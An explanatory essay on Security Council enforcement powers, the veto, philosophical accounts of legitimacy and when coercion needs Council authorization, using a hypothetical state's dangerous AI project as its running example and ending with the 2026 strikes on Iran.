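# Security Council Authorization, the Veto and the Legitimacy of Coercion

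## The Security Council, its enforcement powers and the veto

The United Nations (UN) Security Council, a body of fifteen states, has primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can order all 193 UN member states to apply sanctions against a country, and it can permit a military attack that international law would otherwise forbid. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and any one of them can defeat such a measure by voting against it. Only these five states have this power, which is called the veto.

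Suppose that one of those 188 states hosts a project that other governments consider dangerous, such as building a highly capable AI system, and the Council votes to shut it down. The host government objects, but it holds no seat that year, and even with one it could not have blocked the vote alone. Whether the Council rightly stopped that state or stronger states merely outvoted it depends on who voted, by what rule, and whether the resolution ordered other states to act or only allowed them to.

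### Seats and votes

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council. The article still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia now holds the Soviet one.

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten members by a two-thirds majority. They serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Under Article 23, the Assembly should consider first a candidate's contribution to peace and security, and also geographical balance. In practice, each region has a fixed number of seats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (2026) lists three for Africa, one for Eastern Europe, and two each for the Asia-Pacific, for Latin America and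 the Caribbean, and for Western Europe and a few others.

Regional groups often agree on a candidate beforehand, which leaves the Assembly little choice. For the election of June 2026, Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) listed seven candidates for five seats, with Zimbabwe and Trinidad and Tobago running unopposed. The other three seats were contested. Germany, a member six times before, lost to Austria and Portugal. Kyrgyzstan, which had never served, beat the Philippines by 142 votes to 49 in a fourth round, according to UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026). A government without a seat may join a discussion when the Council considers that government's interests specially affected, but it may not vote.

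Under Article 27, each Council member has one vote, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour. Except on procedural matters, it also needs "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, those words would require all five to vote yes. In settled practice, however, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. The handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* records that an early Council president, from Syria, described this practice as already established and that no member challenged the statement.

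South Africa challenged the practice in 1971. It was then occupying Namibia in defiance of the UN, and the Council had asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, about the legal consequences. South Africa argued that the request was void because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. It found that Council members had long and uniformly treated abstention as no bar to adoption, and that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". In theory, nine elected members could therefore adopt a binding measure while all five permanent members abstained.

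The permanent members cannot adopt anything by themselves either, since they need at least four elected members to reach nine votes. Any seven elected members can therefore block a draft by withholding their votes, which leaves only eight possible votes. On 11 March 2026, Russia proposed a resolution calling for an immediate halt to military activities in the Middle East. China Daily's *UN Security Council fails to pass resolution calling for immediate halt* (2026) reported that Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia voted for it, the United States and Latvia voted against, and nine members abstained. The nine were France, the United Kingdom and seven elected members. The abstentions of those seven would have defeated the draft even if every other member had voted for it.

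The American vote against that draft was not a veto. A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only when the draft would otherwise pass, which takes nine votes. *As seen with Venezuela, Council members are increasingly using votes to highlight* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) describes both kinds of failure on a single day in February 2019. An American draft on Venezuela won nine votes, but China and Russia vetoed it. A rival Russian draft failed without a veto because it won only four.

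The veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Charter also contains a narrow rule against judging one's own case. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, or on the settlement of local disputes through regional bodies. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that this rule applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists, so it did not apply to Namibia, which the Council had taken up as a "situation". Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, has no equivalent rule. A permanent member could therefore veto measures against the dangerous project even if the project were on its own territory.

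### From a finding to sanctions

The Council's power over the host state in the example begins with two promises that every UN member makes on joining. In Article 24, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it "acts on their behalf". In Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a decision under Article 25 binds members outside the Council as well as Council members that voted against it.

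To use its enforcement powers, the Council must first find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A breach or an act of aggression implies that someone has already used violence, but a threat need not, so a project that has harmed nobody so far could only qualify as a threat. The political scientist Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, stresses that this finding is a political judgment left to the Council's discretion. The finding does not imply that the target has broken any law, so the Council could declare a government's project a threat even if that government had kept every treaty it signed.

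Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and the host government could cite it to argue that what happens in its own laboratories is its own affair. But the same sentence exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Hurd points out that because the Council decides what counts as a threat to international peace, it also decides where the protection for domestic matters stops.

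The Council must act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles in the Charter's opening chapter, which include respect for justice and for the sovereign equality of states. These are legal limits, but the Charter gives a target of the Council's measures no procedure for enforcing them. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice started from a presumption that a resolution is valid if a UN organ passed it under its own rules. The Court went on to examine South Africa's objections, but the case was before it only because the Council had asked for advice.

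The Council can call for provisional measures under Article 40 once it has made the finding, or while it is still considering what to do. It might ask the host government to suspend the project for some months, without prejudice to that government's rights or claims. If the government ignores the call, the Council must take account of the failure.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It lists interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic ties, but the Council can devise others. It might act against the project by forbidding all states to sell the host certain equipment, or by ordering banks everywhere to freeze the funds of the people who run the project. The Council has taken comparable measures against whole countries. It imposed a mandatory arms embargo on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) in 1966, followed by comprehensive economic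 sanctions in 1968, and it imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), those two countries were the only targets of Council sanctions during the Cold War.

The duties that Article 41 creates fall mostly on states other than the target, because they must stop trading with it. Sometimes there is no target state. In resolution 1373 of September 2001, the Council required every government to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze the assets of those involved. Hurd compares the result to a treaty obligation that the states had not negotiated or signed. A country that suffers special economic harm from carrying out sanctions has a right to consult the Council under Article 50, but the article does not provide for compensation.

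### Force without an army

Article 42 lets the Council take "action by air, sea, or land forces", including blockades, if it considers that sanctions and other measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council can therefore go straight to force if it judges that an embargo would be too slow. It could easily reach that judgment about a project close to completion, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

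The drafters of the Charter expected the Council to have troops available. Under Article 43, member states were to sign agreements specifying the forces they would provide, their readiness and where they would be stationed. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, was to give them strategic direction. Under Article 44, a state without a seat on the Council could take part in decisions about the use of its own contingent. None of this came about. Hurd writes that the obligation to supply forces "has never been activated and may not exist any more".

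The Security Council adopts a resolution authorizing states to use force for a stated purpose, and willing states send their own forces under their own commanders. The resolution usually authorizes "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", which diplomats on all sides understand to include force. The best-known example is resolution 678, adopted in November 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It authorized the states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use all necessary means to reverse the invasion unless Iraq complied with the Council's earlier resolutions by 15 January 1991.

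In such a resolution, the Council may name the states or the regional organization that can act, set an expiry date, require regular reports or rule out certain operations. If it sets few of these limits, the states that act have wide latitude to decide what is "necessary". States also decide whether to act at all. A vote to destroy the project's buildings would in practice allow some willing air force to destroy them, and if no government volunteered, the buildings would stand. The governments most able to volunteer are largely those that hold vetoes. Hurd put the permanent members' share of world military spending at more than 60 percent, based on figures from 2012.

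### Recommending, requiring and permitting

Security Council resolutions can have different legal effects, and a single resolution may have several in successive paragraphs. Under Article 39, the Council may "make recommendations, or decide what measures shall be taken". States are free to ignore a recommendation, but Article 25 obliges them to carry out a decision. An authorization to use force gives the states it addresses a legal right they did not have before, without obliging them to use it.

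The Council could combine all of these against the project. It could recommend that the host government negotiate with its neighbours, require it to admit inspectors, require all other states to stop supplying it, and permit willing states to use their navies to search ships bound for its ports. States would then be legally bound to stop selling equipment, but not to send their navies.

The wording of a resolution does not always show whether it is binding. In a 1970 resolution on Namibia, the Council "calls upon" all states to refrain from certain dealings with South Africa, and some argued before the International Court of Justice that such language was only an exhortation. The Court answered that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances. An earlier resolution in the same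 series had recalled the members' obligations under Article 25. The Court concluded, by eleven votes to four, that member states had a legal duty to refrain from those dealings. It also rejected the view that only Chapter VII measures can bind, because Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general. To avoid such arguments, the Council now commonly states that it is "acting under Chapter VII" and uses "decides" when it means to create a duty.

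### Priority over other treaties

Binding measures can conflict with agreements that states have already made. A neighbour of the host state, for example, may have a trade agreement that requires it to let through equipment the Council has just banned. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. Carrying out Council decisions is a Charter obligation, so the embargo takes precedence, and the host cannot hold its neighbour to the trade agreement while the embargo lasts.

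The scope of this priority is less certain. *The Scope of the Supremacy Clause of the United Nations Charter* (2008) describes the article's precise meaning as "something of a mystery", and examines whether it extends beyond treaties to other contractual arrangements and to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. The priority may also not cover permissions, because Article 103 refers to obligations, and a navy that the Council has merely allowed to search ships has no obligation to search them. If its government had promised the host free passage in an earlier treaty, it would have to argue that a permission from the Council overrides that promise just as an order would. Many lawyers accept this argument, although the wording of Article 103 does not state it, because the Council has no troops at its command and could otherwise do little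 under Article 42.

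## Legitimacy: legal permission, public acceptance and moral right

The host government can call the Security Council's resolution against the dangerous project illegitimate even if the Council followed every rule in passing it. The government could mean that the Council broke the law, that few people believe the Council had a right to decide, or that the Council had no such right, whatever people believe. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

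A resolution is legal if it conforms with international law, above all the UN Charter. It has sociological legitimacy if governments or publics believe it is rightful. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the moral right to decide or permit something, and people can be wrong about whether it does.

### How the three come apart

Political scientists mostly study legitimacy as a belief. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd asks why states follow rules when no world government enforces them. States may fear coercion, act from self-interest or believe that the rule ought to be obeyed, and Hurd uses "legitimacy" only for that belief. A government might join the embargo on the project only because it fears losing foreign aid, so joining would not by itself prove that it accepts the Council's right to decide.

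Governments can accept a practice that the text of the law does not allow. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the great powers promised the other delegations that an abstention by a permanent member would count as a veto. But almost from its first meetings, the Council did not treat abstentions as vetoes, after a Soviet delegate stormed out and the remaining members kept making decisions. In Hurd's view, this violated the strict letter of the Charter, but governments accepted it because it was useful. By the time the International Court of Justice approved the practice in 1971, acceptance had in effect changed the law.

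A measure can also be lawful without being morally right. From 1999, the Council required all states to freeze the assets of people it listed as connected with terrorism. The European Union froze the assets of one of them, a Saudi national named Kadi. As Hurd recounts, the European Court of Justice found that Kadi had received no hearing, no reasons and no judicial review, and it annulled the European regulation. The Court did not rule on the Council's resolution, which the Charter still obliged states to carry out, but the unfairness to Kadi had begun with the Council's list. Some argue that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was the opposite case, morally right but unlawful. Thakur (2010), in *Law, Legitimacy and United Nations*, recalls that an independent commission called it illegal but legitimate.

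Whether people believe an actor is legitimate can also differ from whether it has a moral right to act. In the nineteenth century, most European governments regarded colonial conquest as rightful, but that belief gave them no moral right to it. The conquered peoples mostly did not share the belief, so any claim about sociological legitimacy has to specify whose belief it concerns. An honest and competent inspection agency might have a moral right to visit the project's laboratories even if the public distrusted it.

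### Five effects of an authorization

If the Council does have a moral right to decide, its vote against the project could change what people may or must do in several ways. It could also change what they should believe. The possible effects are:

1. a permission to coerce, so that states that use sanctions or force against the project do no wrong to the host;
2. a duty on others not to interfere, so that an ally of the host may not escort its ships through a blockade;
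3. a duty on the target to comply, so that the host must shut the project down;
4. a duty on third states to help, so that a country that makes the equipment must stop selling it, even at a loss;
5. a reason to believe that the measure is warranted, so that someone who knows little about the project should think it more dangerous after the vote than before.

The resolution might have some of these effects without the others. A permission only removes an existing duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes the Council's authorization of force as a waiver of the general prohibition on war. The World Trade Organization does something similar when it lets a state retaliate against a trading partner that has broken the rules. Some philosophers infer that such bodies need less justification than a government that imposes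 new duties. The encyclopedia entry questions this inference because the decisions affect people's lives profoundly either way. In the example, the host would lose its protection against attack, and that loss may matter more to its citizens than any new duty.

A permission also does not protect the state that uses it from interference. Two people who see a coin on the pavement are both free to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. In the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, each has a liberty, meaning no duty to refrain, but not a claim right, which would put a duty on the other. A navy with only a liberty could search the host's ships without doing wrong, but an ally could also obstruct it without doing wrong.

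The Council could create duties for the host or its suppliers only if it had what Hohfeld called a power, the ability to change what others are obliged to do. Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* treats legitimate authority as a power of this kind. The fifth effect requires no power over anyone, just as a good car mechanic can give a driver a strong reason to replace the brakes without having the right to impose the repair.

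### Binding because of who decided

If the project is about to kill people in other countries, the host ought to stop it regardless of the Council's vote, and the vote may add little to that duty. The vote matters more when the host sincerely believes the project is safe. The question then is whether the Council can still oblige the host to stop it.

It can do so only if its decisions give what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called content-independent reasons, which come from the source of a decision and not from the merits of what it requires. Whether such reasons exist is disputed. In *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, Flanigan argues that people have reasons to obey a law because it is the law, and that these reasons sometimes amount to an obligation.

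Authority may also rule out some of the reasons for not complying. A country that makes the equipment might want to sell it for the income, out of friendship with the host, and because its own engineers think the project is harmless. The country would weigh an ordinary reason against these, but if the Council's decision is what Scherz, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, calls an exclusionary reason, the country must disregard some of them.

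It is a lot to expect states to obey Security Council resolutions they think are mistaken, but an institution that binds only those who agree with it cannot settle disagreements. If states obeyed only the resolutions they thought correct, an embargo would hold only among countries that were willing to join it anyway. The duty to obey has limits, since no authority can oblige anyone to commit an atrocity. Defenders of content-independence, the view that a resolution can bind states even if it is wrong, therefore have to show only that the Council can bind states when it makes ordinary mistakes.

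A Council vote gives states a reason to believe that a measure is warranted, but that reason weakens as other evidence comes in. A supplier whose own inspectors have spent a month in the laboratories may reasonably give the vote little weight as evidence. However, if the supplier has a content-independent duty to stop selling, which holds whatever the merits of the measure, the inspectors' report does not cancel it.

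### Raz: following the Council to do better

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to that of another. Raz's answer, the service conception, is that an authority's claim to obedience rests on a service it does for its subjects. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds at least three conditions in it:

- The normal justification condition requires that subjects act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by using their own judgment.
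- The dependence condition requires the authority to base its directives on those same reasons.
- The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.

"Reasons" here does not mean wishes or interests. A government may have every reason to stop a project it profits from, and it may be mistaken about what its reasons are.

The Council could meet the first condition by coordinating states. Suppose twenty countries make the equipment and all have good reason to want the project stopped. If only one stops selling, it loses business to the other nineteen and achieves nothing. If the Council bans a single list of goods from a single date, each country does better by following that list than by drawing up its own, even if a slightly better list was possible.

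The Council could also meet the condition by judging the danger more accurately than a state would. A small state with no specialists might be right more often if it trusted the Council, but a large state with good intelligence might not. The same resolution could therefore bind one state and not another. The dependence condition would require members to base their votes on the danger rather than, for example, on a wish to protect their own companies from a competitor.

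The host might invoke the independence condition and say that its research is its own affair. Scherz accepts that states have a domain of sovereign decisions but argues that it is narrow. A government's choices affect its citizens and often people abroad, so few concern only the state itself. A project that endangers the host's neighbours would clearly fall outside that domain.

Raz adds that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects", since people cannot reliably follow an authority they cannot identify. This requirement is hard for the Council to meet. Scherz discusses the philosopher Fabienne Peter's argument that on many political questions nobody has a sufficiently justified belief about what should be done. If experts disagree about whether the project is dangerous, states may be unable to tell whether the Council judges better than they do. This problem weakens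 the argument from coordination less, because governments can see that one common list works better than twenty separate ones, provided there is good reason to stop the project.

Critics object that even a body that satisfies Raz's conditions might have no right to give orders. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) argues that the benefit of following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason for attributing authority to them. A driver may do better by always following the mechanic's advice, but does not wrong the mechanic by ignoring it. Likewise, a state that ignored a wise Council might be foolish without violating anyone's right.

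In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) argues that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Good results do not seem to be enough if most people have no say in the decision. Thakur makes a similar complaint about the choice of Ban Ki-moon as UN Secretary-General, who took office in 2007. In the Council's informal polls, Ban received the most support and no opposition from a permanent member. Shashi Tharoor came second, but withdrew after a negative vote from the United States. Thakur accepts that Ban's election was perfectly legal, but objects that 177 of the 192 member states had no part in choosing between the two.

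### Buchanan: justified power without a right to obedience

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, defines legitimacy as being morally justified in using power. Buchanan distinguishes this from authority, which also requires a right to be obeyed, so that people who disobey wrong the government or their fellow citizens. Buchanan concludes that virtually no government has this right, but that this matters little because people can have excellent reasons to comply without owing compliance to their rulers.

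On this account, a body that makes and enforces laws is legitimate if it meets three requirements. It must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power. It must do so by means that respect those rights. And it must not have gained its position by wrongly removing a legitimate predecessor.

The argument for these requirements starts from the premise that everyone has a duty to help ensure that all people have institutions that protect their basic rights, as long as the burden is not excessive. Buchanan holds that this is a duty of justice, and one so basic that nobody has a right not to be coerced when coercion is needed to make them fulfil it. Protecting everyone's rights requires institutions with coercive power. Those who run such institutions therefore violate nobody's rights merely by coercing people for this purpose, though their methods may.

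Buchanan wrote about bodies that try to monopolize lawmaking and enforcement within a territory, which the Council does only in part. Applying his first requirement to the Council would mean examining its record, including the wars and massacres it failed to stop. Applying the second would mean scrutinizing its methods. Thakur argues that economic sanctions, unlike wars, place the burden of harm solely on civilians, mainly women and children. Freezing the funds of the people who run the project would spare the host's population, but could repeat the unfairness of the Kadi case. The third requirement is easier to meet, since states created the Council by treaty, without overthrowing anyone.

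If the Council passed these tests, Buchanan's account would most directly support a permission to coerce. It would also support a limited duty on third states to help, because it holds that there is a duty to support institutions that protect rights. A supplier, for example, would not have to ruin its economy to honour the embargo. The account would not give the Council a right to the host's obedience, though the host might still be obliged to stop the project because of the danger to others.

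Buchanan adds that where democratic authorization of power is possible, only a democratic government is legitimate. The world has no functioning global parties or elections, so the Council does not straightforwardly fail this requirement. But the requirement rests on a more general principle that if people are moral equals, someone has to explain why some of them and not others should hold power. The five permanent members owe such an explanation even if a world election is impossible.

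### Different standards for different powers

Raz and Buchanan give general tests of legitimacy, but the Council has several different functions. Scherz and Zysset, in *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity*, argue that the standards for an institution should depend on its purpose and the powers it uses. They define an institution as legitimate if it gives people sufficient content-independent reasons to comply and not to interfere, in a way compatible with everyone's equal autonomy. The more an institution can restrict the self-government of states and individuals, the stricter its procedures must be.

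Some purposes rule out legitimacy from the start. Scherz and Zysset's example is a guild of murderers, whose purpose is unacceptable even if it never kills anyone. The Council passes this test easily, whether its purpose is peace between states or also the protection of human rights. The verdict on its powers is more mixed:

| The Council's power | In the example | Scherz and Zysset's judgment |
|---|---|---|
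| Deciding on measures in a particular case | Sanctions or force against this one project | Transparency partly legitimizes it, but the veto needs restrictions |
| Making general rules for all states | A worldwide licensing rule for all such projects | States need more equal participation, so the General Assembly should do it |
| Referring situations to the International Criminal Court | Sending possible crimes connected with the project to the Court's prosecutor | A political body should not have this power, because a court must be impartial |

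The difference between the first two rows would matter for AI. Chesterman (2025) lists AI with climate change among the new threats that test the Council's mandate and legitimacy. If the Council responded to AI with permanent rules for every country, like those in its 2001 resolution on terrorist financing, it would need a stronger justification than for an order against a single laboratory.

Scherz and Zysset regard the Council's unequal membership as a severe problem. They distinguish between an institution's accountability to those who gave it power and its accountability to everyone who must follow its rules. The Council may meet the first standard, since states created it by treaty, but Scherz and Zysset consider the second the right one because only it protects everyone's autonomy. They still conclude that the inequality is "not a completely delegitimising feature", because peace is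 important and they assume that no fairer and equally effective body is feasible at present.

Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Scherz and Zysset did not assess how effective the Council is, and a poor record could change the balance. They also recognize that an institution may help keep alternatives to it infeasible. The permanent members can block any amendment to the Charter, including one that would remove their privileges. If a fairer Council is infeasible only because they refuse it, their refusal is a weak reason to oblige everyone else to obey the current one.

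As a first improvement, Scherz and Zysset favour a proposal by Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland that permanent members should explain their vetoes publicly and not use them in cases of genocide and similar crimes. A public explanation would let other states judge whether a veto rested on reasons they could accept, but the veto would still block the measure.

The veto could undermine some effects of an authorization and leave others intact. For example, other states might be morally free to act against the project even if the host had no duty to obey the Council. This leaves open which of the five effects survive the veto.

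## Lawfulness: which coercion needs the Council's authorization

One possible effect of an authorization is a permission to coerce, and a permission matters only where the law would otherwise forbid the act. If states may already refuse to sell equipment to the host of the dangerous project, they do not need the Security Council to allow it, and a veto takes nothing from them. Yet it is often argued that the Council alone can make coercion lawful. Applied to the project, the argument runs:

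1. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other.
2. The only exceptions are self-defence and an authorization by the Council under Chapter VII.
3. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, on wider readings, an imminent one.
4. A project under construction is neither.
5. States may therefore coerce the host only if the Council authorizes it.

The argument's premises are only about force, but it draws a conclusion about all coercion, which also includes measures such as embargoes and frozen bank accounts. At best, it shows that states need the Council's authorization to use force. Even that depends on what counts as force, how complete the list of exceptions is and when self-defence begins.

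### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define force. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out rules that a group of legal experts drafted over six years. The experts did not find a complete definition, but they largely agreed that force includes acts that kill or injure people or do more than trivial damage to property. It can also include acts that do no damage, such as firing a missile that misses. A spy flight is not force, although it violates the sovereignty of the state it flies over.

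Graham's manual treats the Charter's words about territory and independence as an example that the drafters added to reassure states, not as a limit on the ban on force. On this reading, the ban covers a government that bombs the project's buildings and leaves, even if it takes no territory and overthrows nobody. The ban also binds states outside the UN as customary law. Its core is a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside by treaty.

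The list of exceptions leaves out consent. If the project belonged to an armed group and the host government asked for help, a foreign air force could bomb the site without violating Article 2(4). Consent must be clear and free, so agreement given under threat of attack would be invalid. Graham also lists action by regional organizations, which again requires a Council decision, and the rescue of a state's own nationals from imminent danger abroad. Neither exception would let a coalition stop the project against the host's will without going to the Council.

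### When self-defence begins

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments differ over how early a state may act. Germany holds that a state may not strike a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack, according to a paper on cyber operations quoted in Graham's manual. France would act against a cyberattack that is certain and about to begin, but rejects preventive self-defence. In 2017, Australia's attorney-general argued that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Some other states, especially in the Global South, reject any right to strike first, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye.

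Even the widest of these positions requires more than a dangerous capability. Graham's manual distinguishes conduct that points to a particular coming attack from the mere means to attack combined with a presumed intention to do so, and treats force in the second case as unlawful. The leading precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, discusses in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). The Council condemned the bombing unanimously. The United States, which voted for the resolution, explained that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another was not in itself enough to justify defensive force.

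The best counterargument concerns weapons that leave no time to respond. An American document of 1946, quoted in Graham's manual, proposed that "armed attack" should now include certain steps preliminary to dropping an atomic bomb. The same reasoning might apply to an AI system that could disable a neighbour's defences within minutes of being finished. But this reasoning assumes that the host state intends to attack. The host in the example may have no such plan, and the danger may be that it loses control of what it builds. Graham's manual finds no clear basis for saying that a state can violate Article 2(4) by accident or negligence, so such a loss of control would probably not be an armed attack, even if it were days away. Self-defence is therefore a stronger justification for force against a hostile project than against a reckless one, although the reckless project may be more dangerous.

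A neighbour might instead plead necessity. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility. The articles allow this plea for some breaches of law when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, but not for breaches of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggressive force.

A project under construction is not an attack, so only the Council can make an air strike lawful against an unwilling host that is neither attacking nor about to attack. If the host were already using an early version to shut down power stations abroad, the victims could defend themselves, provided the attacks were grave enough and the force used in response was necessary and proportionate. They would have to report to the Council at once and stop if it imposed a binding ceasefire.

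### Five measures against the project

Most of the other measures that states might take do not need the Council, or need it only in some circumstances.

| Measure | Is the Council's authorization necessary? |
|---|---|
| Export ban | No, though a trade treaty with the host may stand in the way |
| Countermeasures | No, if the host has first broken an obligation and the response does not involve force |
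| Inspections agreed by treaty | No, as long as inspectors stay within what the host accepted |
| Cyber sabotage | Yes if it does serious physical damage, outside self-defence; otherwise uncertain |
| Air strikes | Yes, unless the host consents or the strikes are lawful self-defence |

States have no general duty to trade with each other. Developing countries have argued that economic pressure from rich ones amounts to force, but Graham notes that such claims have not won acceptance. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua violated a friendship treaty between the two countries, but not the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A country that makes the project's equipment could therefore stop selling it without anyone's permission, unless it had promised to trade. It would need the Council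 to oblige its competitors to stop too, and the Council's order would also override any treaty promising trade.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but that the law excuses as a response to an earlier breach. If the host had signed a treaty limiting such projects and then violated it, another party to the treaty could suspend an aviation agreement with the host and turn away its airlines. Under the International Law Commission's articles, that party would first have to call on the host to comply, then keep its response proportionate and end it once the host complied. The articles leave open whether a state that the breach did not injure may take countermeasures too. If the host never signed such a treaty, there may be no breach to justify countermeasures, but the Council can act without one.

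Inspections rest on the host state's consent, which it can give in advance by joining a treaty. Without that consent, inspectors who entered a laboratory would be exercising one state's power on another's territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, stated the rule against this in the *Lotus* case of 1927. If the host refused to join the treaty or lawfully withdrew from it, other states could offer it money or threaten to stop trading, but they could not send inspectors in on their own authority. The Council can impose inspections on an unwilling government, as it did on Iraq in 1991.

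Cyber sabotage is hard to classify because the most effective attack may cause no physical damage. Stuxnet, a malicious program, probably counts as force because it wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Erasing a nearly finished AI model could set the project back further without damaging any machine. Under the test of physical damage, this is not clearly force, though it might violate the host state's sovereignty. France holds that such cyber operations can violate sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids them and that the limit is the ban on coercive intervention. A Council authorization would settle the question for the operation it covered.

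### Implied authorization and Kosovo

Governments that want to use force and expect a veto often claim that the Council has already agreed. White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, points out that the states that went to war over Kosovo and Iraq tried to justify their actions under existing resolutions.

In 1998 the Council adopted three resolutions under Chapter VII on Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia, where government forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels and driving civilians from their homes. The resolutions imposed an arms embargo and demanded a ceasefire but did not authorize force, and Russia was expected to veto any draft that did. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia anyway. Two days later, a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing failed by three votes to twelve. After Yugoslavia gave in, the Council authorized an international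 force to keep order in Kosovo.

Each step in this sequence is weak as a source of legal permission, although supporters of the bombing could argue that the Council approved it by making demands, refusing to condemn their enforcement and then building on the result. The Council had authorized force in 1990 with the words "all necessary means", and it did not use them here. Rejecting a condemnation is not the same as approving the act. If it were, a permanent member could start a war, veto the draft condemning it and cite the draft's failure as authorization. Russia's defeat did not depend on a veto, so it is good evidence that most Council members tolerated the bombing, but states can tolerate an act without making it lawful. The later resolution authorized a force for the period after the bombing and did not declare the bombing legal.

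In 2003, the United States and the United Kingdom argued that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and that this revived the Council's 1990 authorization of force to free Kuwait. White objects to such readings because a resolution expresses the will of the Council as a body, not the sum of its members' wishes. On this view, two members cannot give an authorization that the Council has withheld. White also thinks that permanent members have abused the law far more than the Council has, in how they interpret resolutions, cast vetoes and neglect their responsibilities.

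Another defence of the Kosovo intervention does not rely on the Council. The United Kingdom claims a right of humanitarian intervention if there is generally accepted evidence of extreme, large-scale distress that needs urgent relief, if force is the only practicable way to save lives, and if the force is limited to that aim. Graham finds very little support for this right in what states do. At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed to protect populations from genocide and similar crimes by acting "through the Security Council". Even the British version would not easily justify force against the project, because the project has not yet harmed anyone.

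In *Hegemonic Intervention as Legitimate Use of Force*, Skordas (2007) accepts that interventions like Kosovo may be illegal on their face but still calls them legitimate. By legitimacy Skordas means support from states and international institutions, which is closer to sociological legitimacy than to a moral right. Once major powers have intervened to contain a serious risk, other states have little choice but to back them, because failure would be more destabilizing than success. This explains why the Council helped to run Kosovo after a war it had not authorized. But states that back an intervention afterward might not have agreed to it beforehand, and Skordas does not claim that a new legal rule has emerged. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend action, though lawyers dispute whether a recommendation can make force lawful.

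### The strikes on Iran in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier and agreed to continue talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The article concludes that neither exception to the UN Charter's ban on force applied, because the Council had not authorized the attack, the United States had not asked it to, and Iran was not attacking either country at the time.

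The United States had already bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. The United States' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) justified the bombing as collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state, and described the aim as removing the threat that Iran's nuclear programme posed to Israel. Iran replied in a letter to the United Nations (2025) that a state may act in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs.

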